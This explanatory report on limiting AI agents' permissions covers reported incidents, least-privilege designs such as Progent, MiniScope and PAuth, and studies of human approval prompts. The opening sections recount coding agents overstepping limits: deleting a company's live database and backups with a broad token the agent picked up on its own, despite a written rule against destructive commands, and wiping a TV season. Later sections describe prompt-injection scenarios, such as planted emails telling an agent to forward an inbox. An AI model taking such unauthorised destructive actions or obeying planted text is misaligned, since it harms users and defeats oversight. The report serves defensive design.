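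### A database deleted in nine seconds

In the GitHub attack, a stranger's text led an agent to misuse its user's permissions. An agent can also do serious damage with its permissions without being attacked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that respond to an ordinary request by deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user never mentioned. The paper treats this as an authorisation problem, separate from prompt injection and from a lack of ability.

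The best-documented case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's live database and backups from Railway, its cloud host, with a single command that took nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars.

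Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to solve the problem on its own, using a token meant for a limited purpose but with broad permissions on Railway. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent met an obstacle and turned to something more powerful.

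The token did not need permission to delete storage volumes, the virtual disks that hold a system's data. A token without that permission would have prevented this deletion. Limiting the token to the staging environment might not have been enough, because if staging and the live system shared the volume, deleting it in staging could still have destroyed the live data. The agent wrote that it had not checked whether they shared it, in an explanation that Crane published and Jacobs quotes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, however, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake without having information about what caused it.

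PocketOS may not have been able to remove that permission. Techzine blames tokens whose permissions cannot be divided finely, the same problem Bishop described with systems that offer "write" but not "append". In that case, the company's best option was to keep the token where the agent could not use it. Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the agent than on the model. Railway asked for no confirmation before the deletion, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. With a recent backup elsewhere, the same mistake could have set the company back only a few hours. The newest usable copy was three months old, so Crane and his customers had to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

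Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) gives a different version, in which the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources. The same article includes the agent's statement that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Both versions involve the same excess permission. The agent also had a written rule against running certain destructive commands unless the user requested them, but like the instructions in the experiments, the rule could not stop the agent from running them.

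### Two more deletions

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports a similar loss in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live system for a test system and destroyed the database, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov blames unrestricted permissions. If the agent's work concerned only the test system, it had no need to change the live database, and a credential that worked only for the test database would have prevented the loss despite the agent's mistake.

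The unnecessary permission is harder to identify in the third case. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of a television programme, along with months of work. If the agent's job was to read or add files, it did not need permission to delete any, and withholding that permission would have saved the season. If its job was to clear out old files, it did need that permission, and the company would have had to limit it to certain folders or keep a copy of the finished episodes where the agent could not delete it.

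News reports like these show that a company can lose months of work because an agent had one permission to delete that it did not need. They cannot show how often such losses happen, because nobody writes about the agents that had the same permissions and deleted nothing. Agents have also got into systems that nobody had authorised them to use, and trimming the permissions an organisation has granted would not necessarily prevent that.

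## How can an agent's permissions be held to its task?

A firm has to identify the permissions an agent should not have before the agent starts work, and again whenever the task changes. This is harder than identifying them after an incident such as the deletion at PocketOS. The firm can begin with a rule that doesn't require predicting how the agent will behave.

### The overlap rule

An agent should hold at most the permissions that its user has, that its current task needs, and that its organisation allows any agent to have. If *U*, *T* and *O* are these three sets, the agent's permissions *A* must satisfy

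*A* ⊆ *U* ∩ *T* ∩ *O*.

Suppose Sam asks his GitHub assistant to fix a failing build in his public repository, and his firm doesn't let agents delete repositories:

| Permission | Sam has it | The task needs it | The firm allows it for agents | The assistant gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository's code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Change the repository's code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
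| Read Sam's private repositories | yes | no | yes | no |
| Delete the repository | yes | no | no | no |
| Change the build server's settings | no | yes | yes | no |

In the last row, the task needs something that Sam isn't allowed to do. The assistant has to tell him so, and he can ask whoever runs the server. When Sam only wants a summary of the repository's issues, *T* shrinks to two permissions, and the assistant gets two of the roughly 2,000 tool-and-repository combinations that his broad token would allow.

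The rule gives a shared agent different permissions for different people. The finance assistant at Tom and Meera's firm, for example, could read the salary file when Meera asks for last month's total pay, but not when Tom does. If both join one conversation, the assistant should use only the permissions they share, which in the firm's table means reading the staff handbook. Otherwise Tom would see salaries that the assistant had looked up for Meera. He could also learn them if the assistant kept Meera's figures in memory and used them to answer him, so the firm has to keep their conversations separate.

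Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar design, with a limit for each role, a program that classifies the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. The list could rule out the lethal trifecta, which the overlap rule would allow whenever a task needed all three properties.

When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, or sub-agent, the sub-agent should get only those of the first agent's permissions that its part of the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes authority in a well-designed system as shrinking at every handover. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents one way to arrange this for coding agents. The system predicts what authority the whole task will need before it receives any text from the repository, and sets that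 prediction as a fixed limit. An agent that hands over work must state how much authority the sub-agent should have, within that limit.

Sub-agents that each have only a few permissions can still combine them. Suppose one can read private code and write notes in a shared folder, while another can read the folder and post in public. Together they can publish the private code, which neither could do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes drawing an arrow between two agents when one can write something the other can read, or when they can talk to each other, and then examining what the connected agents could do together. The theory identifies possible combinations but does not show that real agents would use them.

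### Official guidance on agents' access

Organisations that follow NIST's control AC-6 already follow part of the overlap rule, because AC-6 limits both employees and their agents to assigned tasks. A firm that also applied the control's restriction on highly privileged software to its finance assistant could not let the assistant read salaries for Tom.

Guidance on AI agents treats excess access as one risk among several. According to an article in The Hacker News that promotes Token Security's product for controlling agents, recent guidance on the careful adoption of agentic AI services warns of risks from privilege, authentication, accountability, design and behaviour, and advises security teams to address them before agents become part of critical work. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, also has a top ten for agentic applications, which the article says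 includes abuse of identity and privilege, misuse of tools, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents.

The article also suggests its own rules, such as letting a support agent read past tickets but not export customer data in bulk, or letting a finance agent produce reports but not start payments. These rules belong to *O*, the organisation's part of the overlap. A firm can write them before it knows any particular task, but the task's part is harder.

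### Five points at which to cut access

Suppose Sam asks his assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository and send the summary to his team's chat channel. His firm can limit the assistant's access at five points:

1. It can offer the assistant only the tools for reading issues and sending messages.
2. It can make each tool available only when the task calls for it. The assistant has nothing to send until it has read the issues, so the messaging tool can stay off until then.
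3. It can restrict the arguments, which are the details in a tool call. The assistant may read issues in this repository and no other, and send messages only to the team's channel.
4. It can cut down the data that comes back. The summary requires the text of the issues but not their authors' email addresses.
5. It can limit what the assistant passes on. A sub-agent that shortens the text needs the text and no tools.

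Choosing which tools an agent has is the easiest of these limits and the least precise. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. They let developers choose an agent's tools but did not by default check whether each tool call was authorised. If the choice of tools were the only limit, Sam's assistant could use its messaging tool to send anything it had read to anyone.

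Arguments are hard to restrict when an agent works by clicking in a web browser, because a rule about where it may click does little to limit what the click will do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Those messages show whether a click would post a comment or delete an account.

Many developers may not yet limit their agents' permissions. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 people who build agents, nine had controlled which data and tools their agents could use, and eight had limited the tools or how agents used them. At most 17 people, fewer than half, had therefore done either. Microsoft, which sells identity products, also warns that organisations are giving agents work faster than they are adapting their authorisation systems.

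### What a token can carry

Many services issue tokens through OAuth, the standard that apps use to request access to, for example, your calendar. Each token has one or more scopes, and each scope permits a set of operations. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has such a token can usually use it without further proof of identity. A narrow scope and a short lifetime therefore limit what a thief or a misled agent can do with it.

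OAuth token exchange, a 2020 extension of the standard, lets software trade one token for another. Suppose Tom asks the finance assistant to add up the unpaid invoices:

1. The assistant's software sends the firm's token server Tom's token and the assistant's own, and requests permission to read the invoice log.
2. The server applies the overlap rule. Tom may read and write the log, the task needs only reading, and the firm lets agents read it.
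3. The server issues a token that permits reading, works only for the invoice log and expires in five minutes. The token names Tom as the user and the assistant as the party acting for him.
4. The invoice system checks the token at each request and can log both names.
5. If the assistant uses a sub-agent, a further exchange can produce a token with still narrower limits.

The standard leaves the decision in step 2 to the server's owner, so a careless firm could issue a token as broad as Tom's own.

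MCP's current rules similarly recommend that a client start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports. The rules also require a server to recognise that a broad scope can include a narrower one, so it will accept a read-and-write token for a call that only reads. The server therefore detects a missing permission but not an excess one, and somebody else has to stop the client from requesting too much.

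Scopes also do little to limit an action's arguments, such as the amount and recipient of a transfer. A bank can grant an agent permission to make transfers, but an ordinary scope can't limit that permission to sending $100 to Bob. With 20 possible recipients and ten bands of amounts, the bank would need 200 scopes for transfers alone. Sharma and colleagues add that no fixed scope could cover "a quarter of my balance", because nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance. A newer OAuth extension allows exact values in a request, but the user would then have to authorise each call separately.

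*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between checking every call correctly and maintaining least privilege over time, which correct checks don't guarantee. If Sam's assistant reads the issues in one minute and keeps its token for an hour, each call may be proper, but the assistant has access it doesn't need for 59 minutes.

### Progent: rules written from the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a program between the agent and its tools that checks the arguments of every call. A language model writes the rules. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week":

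1. The policy model reads the task and the list of tools, but no outside text. Its first policy permits only a search for emails from Alice with that subject.
2. The agent makes the search, and the program lets it through. The program blocks any call that no rule permits.
3. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails, to go to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes rules for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages.
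4. A solver, which is a program that reasons about logical conditions, finds that the new policy would permit more than the old one. The new policy takes effect only if someone approves it.
5. The agent finds out the user's Slack name. The policy model proposes allowing messages to that name only, and because this just removes permissions, it takes effect at once.
6. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the agent tries to obey, the program blocks the call, because no rule permits sending email.

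If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, a change from *P* to *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The solver tests this by looking for a call that *P*′ permits and *P* does not. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool's output could loosen Progent's policy. With the solver in place, the policy can be loosened only if someone approves the change or the firm has set Progent to approve such changes automatically. A firm can also add fixed rules that override the policy model's, such as a ban on payments that no task can lift.

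Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks that contain planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. Progent approved every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically, so the result did not depend on careful users. The initial policy accounted for most of the reduction, since the rate was 2.5% when that policy stayed fixed. In a second set of tests, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

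According to Shi and colleagues, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. They do not report how much delay Progent adds, but it must add some, because it consults a language model before the task begins and again after tool calls.

Comparing Progent with a cruder method shows why it matters to restrict a tool's arguments as well as access to the tool. In the cruder method, a language model chose the tools for each task in advance and hid the rest. This method let through more attacks than Progent did and made agents fail more legitimate tasks. If a task includes sending a message to Alice, the method must either hide the messaging tool, so that the agent can't finish, or leave it available for messages to anybody.

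Two details of the AgentDojo test make Progent look somewhat stronger than it would be in an office. Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, even when the task didn't need them, so the test mainly covered what agents could change or send. They also left out two attacks that steered an agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because no limit on permissions could prevent those. Some newer models also resist more attacks without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

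### MiniScope: the smallest set of existing permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, distrust limits that a language model has written. MiniScope relies on the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish:

1. Before any task, it collects from each service's documentation which methods, or operations, each scope permits. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, it ranks higher.
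2. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the smallest permissions that cover the plan.
4. If the agent doesn't already have them, the user can allow them always, once or for this session, or refuse.
5. MiniScope gives the agent a session token and keeps the user's real credentials to itself.
6. It checks each call against the permissions and attaches the real credential only if the call is within them.

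For step 3, let *c*ᵥ be the number of methods that scope *v* permits, and let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the solver selects that scope and 0 if not. The solver minimises

Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ,

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more methods than choosing scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan has two calls, and one scope permits the first call and two other methods, while another permits the second call and three different methods. Together they permit seven methods. If a third scope permits both calls and three other methods, it permits only five in total, so the solver selects it.

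The solver compares scopes by how many methods they permit, regardless of how dangerous those methods are. If two scopes both cover a plan, it would pick one that also permits deleting emails over one that also permits two harmless searches. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can replace the count with another measure, but somebody would then have to judge how dangerous each scope is.

They also gave five language models the solver's job, along with the plan and the list of scopes. Three proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the smallest permissions 70–83% of the time, and two open models managed 20–34%. Scope names can be misleading. In Microsoft's Outlook, for example, "Mail.ReadWrite" doesn't include everything in "Mail.Read", though its name suggests it does.

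Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to find excess access in commercial products. They compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their connections to other services with the actions that the products offered there. Six connections requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permission to use 50 methods but needed only 32, and it could modify and delete emails although its listed actions only read them. Claude's connection to Google's file storage requested 45 methods but needed only 27, because of an optional scope for changing and deleting files.

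MiniScope added about 0.1–0.3 seconds to simulated requests that otherwise took three to five seconds. When a language model chose the permissions instead, the slowest kind of request took over 20 seconds. Users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on the simulated users' habits. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it.

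If a planted instruction tells an agent using MiniScope to delete an email and the user has granted only read access, the agent has to request a broader scope, and the user may notice. But if the user has already let the agent send email, MiniScope won't stop it from sending the inbox to a stranger, because MiniScope doesn't check a call's arguments, such as the recipient.

### PAuth: each service works out what to expect

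Sharma and colleagues developed PAuth, which moves the check to the services themselves. Suppose a user tells an agent to use her account at Chase, a bank, to pay a quarter of her balance at Citi, another bank:

1. She reviews the task and submits it, and both banks receive the text.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into the call that Chase should expect, which is a payment from her to Citi of her Citi balance divided by four.
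3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed record of where the number came from, which the agent can't alter without breaking the signature.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100. Chase checks the signature, works out the sum and accepts.

If the agent tried to pay $101, or to send $100 to anybody else, Chase would ask the user first. Once the payment is complete, the agent has no permission left. An ordinary OAuth scope for transfers would have allowed all these payments and later ones too.

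Sharma and colleagues built 100 ordinary tasks and 634 hostile calls with altered amounts, substituted tools or skipped conditions. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. If the cases were independent and typical, the true failure rates could still plausibly be as high as about 3% for ordinary tasks and 0.5% for hostile calls. The design also assumes that the task is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully, but real tasks may be vaguer.

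PAuth protects the user even if an attacker completely controls the agent, but it requires every participating service to run a language model, support the signed records and read the user's task. Progent and MiniScope don't require this cooperation from services.

| | Who or what sets the limits | Where the check takes place | Arguments checked | Attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
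| Progent | A language model, under the firm's fixed rules | Between agent and tools | Yes | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Completion about the same |
| MiniScope | A solver, with the user's approval | Between agent and services | No | Not measured | 0.1–0.3 seconds slower |
| PAuth | A language model at each service | At each service | Yes | 634 of 634 hostile calls blocked | 100 of 100 accepted |

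The attack figures are not comparable because Shi and colleagues counted planted instructions that led an agent to do harm, while Sharma and colleagues gave PAuth altered calls and counted how many it refused.

### When a task turns out to need more

All three systems derive permissions from a task or a plan, but it may be impossible to know at the start what a task will require. Nobody could tell from the request about Alice's email that the agent would have to use Slack. Christodorescu and colleagues raise a similar problem with follow-up requests. A system could clear everything the agent has read and work out new permissions, which is safe but throws away useful work. Otherwise, it has to change the permissions while text from strangers is still in the agent's context.

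Many AgentDojo tasks state their goal clearly, and Progent's first policy was enough for those. Agents completed more tasks when the policy could expand, but only 6% of the policy changes were expansions. An agent that spends a week on a large programming project would probably need far more expansions.

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which adapts the risk budgets that researchers once designed for employees. An agent starts with a few free permissions and can rent others by the minute, within limits that its owner has set. Each permission has a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier then rises with the number of dangerous properties present in the session, which are untrusted text, sensitive data and an outward channel. With *k* of the three present, the cost per minute is

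*m* × (sum of the weights), where *m* = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*/3).

The multiplier is therefore 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, and the system always refuses the request.

Suppose Sam's assistant can read public issues for free. Those are untrusted text, so one property is present from the start:

| What the assistant rents | Properties present | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
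|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public repository's code | Untrusted text | 1.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Read and write that code | Untrusted text, outward channel | 3 | 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 |
| Read one private repository | Untrusted text, sensitive data | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Read a private repository and write to a public one | All three | None | Refused |

To fix a build, the assistant could rent read access to the code for six minutes for 9 points, and then add write access for six more minutes. Repeated requests carry a surcharge, so the second stage is charged at about 14 points a minute instead of 12, bringing the total to 93. Renting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would take 240 points.

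In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the agent has a budget of 600 points that refills at 5 a minute, so it can use at most 900 points in an hour. Write access to one public repository uses at least 9 points a minute, so 900 points would allow at most 100 minutes of access, such as 20 minutes on each of five repositories.

They also simulate an attack in which a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code and publish it. The agent rents read access to eight private repositories before it runs short of points. The system refuses its requests to publish, even after the read access has ended, because the session includes untrusted text and sensitive data. But the agent was still able to read the private code in all eight repositories. The same rule would also stop Sam from deliberately moving some of his private code to a public project, unless he arranged an exception.

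Elastic least privilege is an untested proposal. Parkinson and colleagues chose its numbers for illustration and say its practical effect is an open question. The proposal depends on correct labels for every tool and a record of every credential the agent can reach. An agent using a stray token like the one at PocketOS would bypass the budget. The prices might also have little effect on what agents choose, since in the tests with six tools per task, cost labels alone mostly delayed agents' use of powerful tools.

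### When the task's own text is hostile

An attacker can also target the text from which a system derives permissions. Progent bases its first policy on the user's request, so the policy is trustworthy only if the request is. Zhu and colleagues don't trust everything in a request, because a user may paste in a customer's message without noticing a command inside it. Sharma and colleagues rely on the user to review the task, but someone who pastes in a long email and writes "deal with this" has probably not read every line.

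*Authority Is Not a String* fixes the limit on an agent's permissions before the agent reads anything beyond the request, so later text can't widen it. This doesn't protect against text already in the request, and it would leave the agent unable to finish Alice's list.

The overlap rule gives some protection even when *T*, the set of permissions for the task, is too broad. If a planted sentence causes the policy model to include every permission in *T*, the agent is still limited to *U* ∩ *O*, the permissions that its user has and the firm allows for agents. A firm should therefore use *O* to withhold actions that it could not undo, such as deleting its only backups, rather than rely on a correct reading of the task. It can leave *T* to control less damaging actions, such as reading one more public repository.

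Limits of this kind don't help if the attacker needs only what the task permits. Suppose Tom asks an agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's email, and an attacker has changed the account number in it. The task requires a payment to the account in that email, so even permissions that fit the task perfectly would allow it. To catch the change, the agent or Tom would have to compare the number with one from another source, such as the supplier's earlier invoices.

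## Can people approve an agent's requests for access one at a time?

When an agent needs more access than it has, Progent and MiniScope can ask a person to decide. Many commercial agents do the same before each risky step. A person can refuse a request that no rule covers, but only if they read it and understand what it would do. Parkinson and colleagues warn that narrow permissions shift the burden to users, who are likely to approve large increases in access to get on with their work.

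### What a "yes" covers

An approval prompt pauses the agent until its user answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by default asked for approval before running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) or changing any file.

An approval prompt often shows the command but not its effects. Suppose Sam's assistant asks to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told them too little, with some reports in both groups.

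Sam may have several ways to say yes:

| Answer | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, once | This call | When the call finishes |
| Yes, for this session | Similar calls during the session | When the session ends |
| Always allow | Similar calls in any session | When someone removes the rule |

"Always allow" turns temporary access into standing access. Suppose Sam's assistant needs ten minutes to repair some code, and he chooses "Always allow" when it asks to upload changes. It will still have that permission next month, when it is reading strangers' bug reports. Unlike Lena's one-hour database credential, which expires automatically, Sam's rule lasts until he removes it.

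The rule may also cover much more than the request that led to it. If Sam always allows Python commands, the assistant can do almost anything by writing a Python program. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and many of the rules were this broad. About 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

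Users can't always revoke access they have approved. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had it when reopened. The Claude chatbot also created an email draft without asking, although they had chosen the setting "Needs approval".

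### What a 93% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%. Such high rates could mean that people click without reading, or that most of the requests are harmless.

Let *h* be the share of requests that the user should refuse, *a* the share of harmless requests he approves, and *b* the share of harmful ones he approves. His overall approval rate is

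(1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *b*.

A reviewer's overall approval rate isn't enough to tell whether he is careless. If 7% of requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 93%. If only 1% should be refused, a reviewer who rejected 7% at random would also approve 93%, including 93% of the harmful ones.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the comparison does not measure how many harmful commands they would catch.

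The figure that would show carelessness is *b*. To measure it, researchers have to include requests that they know people should refuse.

### How often people approve harmful requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about whether to approve an agent's requests. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless on its own.

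Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
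| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With the short description, volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. If 1% of requests in ordinary work were unsafe, people who decided as these volunteers did would approve about 91% of all requests, close to Anthropic's 93%. More informative prompts seem to help, but the two most informative kinds took at least twice as long to answer as the short description. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

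*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. These included reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. The rate falls to 32% if we exclude a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and many users might welcome.

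The highest rate comes from a test by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, though the testers who saw that many prompts may have differed from the others.

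The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to a product it sells. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve 59% of the dangerous commands. The three studies used different requests and people, so their rates are not comparable. In all three, though, people approved many requests they should have refused.

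### Asking less often

A firm can reduce the number of prompts by confining the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which the operating system limits which files Claude Code's commands can use and which internet addresses they can reach. The user gets a prompt only when a command tries to go outside those limits. In Anthropic's internal testing, the sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

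With confinement, a person sets a boundary, and software enforces it without judging whether an action is wise. Nobody reviews what the agent does inside the boundary, so the agent could still delete a project's files, and it might publish private code on GitHub if the boundary includes that site. Anthropic adds that sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability.

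Grouping requests also reduces prompts. Yan had 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four groups of actions: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but participants with these rules blocked only 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later and did not assign them at random, which weakens the comparison.

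This method relies on software to decide which group an action belongs to. Yan tested a language model on this task separately, by simulating "never" rules for different types of action. The model let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

Software can also predict what the user would say. For Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 205 people took part in a study about which personal data an imaginary assistant should share with its tools. The researchers then built a model that used each person's earlier answers and those of similar people. They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants:

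- it matched the person's decision 85.1% of the time;
- it granted 15.2% of the requests that the person had refused;
- it refused 14.8% of the requests that the person had granted.

Its accuracy was 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. A firm that automated only those would still leave users to decide about three-quarters of requests.

Participants had granted 69% of the requests in the test, so a program that approved every request would have been right just as often. The model was right only 66.9% of the time when it had none of a person's earlier answers. The test also left out answers that applied only once, which may have been the harder cases.

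"Accuracy" here means agreement with the user, who may be wrong. When participants wrongly thought the assistant needed the data it requested, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes. Wu and colleagues studied only data sharing, so their results may not apply to actions such as deleting a file.

Anthropic now makes auto mode, an automatic reviewer, the default for many Claude Code users. A language model checks whether each risky action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, far more than the testers did. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and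 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

### Approvals that firms have already dropped

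In an October 2026 survey by Illumio, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said that their organisations let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, so it benefits from concern about agents. An organisation that had dropped one trivial approval would count towards the 70%, so the figure doesn't measure how many actions AI can now take without approval.

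Many of these firms may have removed the approval prompts without confining the agent. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, only a quarter of respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, and only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice-president, says firms put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

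### How prompts compare with access reviews

Like a manager in an access review, a user answering prompts has to make many decisions based on technical names that may not explain what a permission does. Both can complete the procedure by approving everything. As with Tom's manager, refusing a request causes an immediate delay, while a bad approval usually does no visible harm.

But a prompt comes before the action, so a refusal can prevent harm, while an access review may come months after the damage is done. Sam also knows what he asked his assistant to do a few minutes ago, whereas a manager may have to guess why an employee received a permission three years earlier. If Sam wrongly refuses a request, the assistant can ask again immediately.

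A manager also sees an employee's permissions together, so she can notice that a clerk can both write cheques and delete the records of them. A prompt usually shows only one step, so a user can easily approve sending report.csv without knowing what is in it. Unlike the manager, Sam also has to judge requests while waiting for the assistant to finish a task he wants done.

Approval prompts are most useful for rare actions that would be hard to undo, such as deleting a database. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could reverse an action. However, Hossain and colleagues measured a review time of 33 seconds with their most informative prompt. At that rate, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes. If confinement cut those requests by 84%, the remaining 16 would take about nine minutes.
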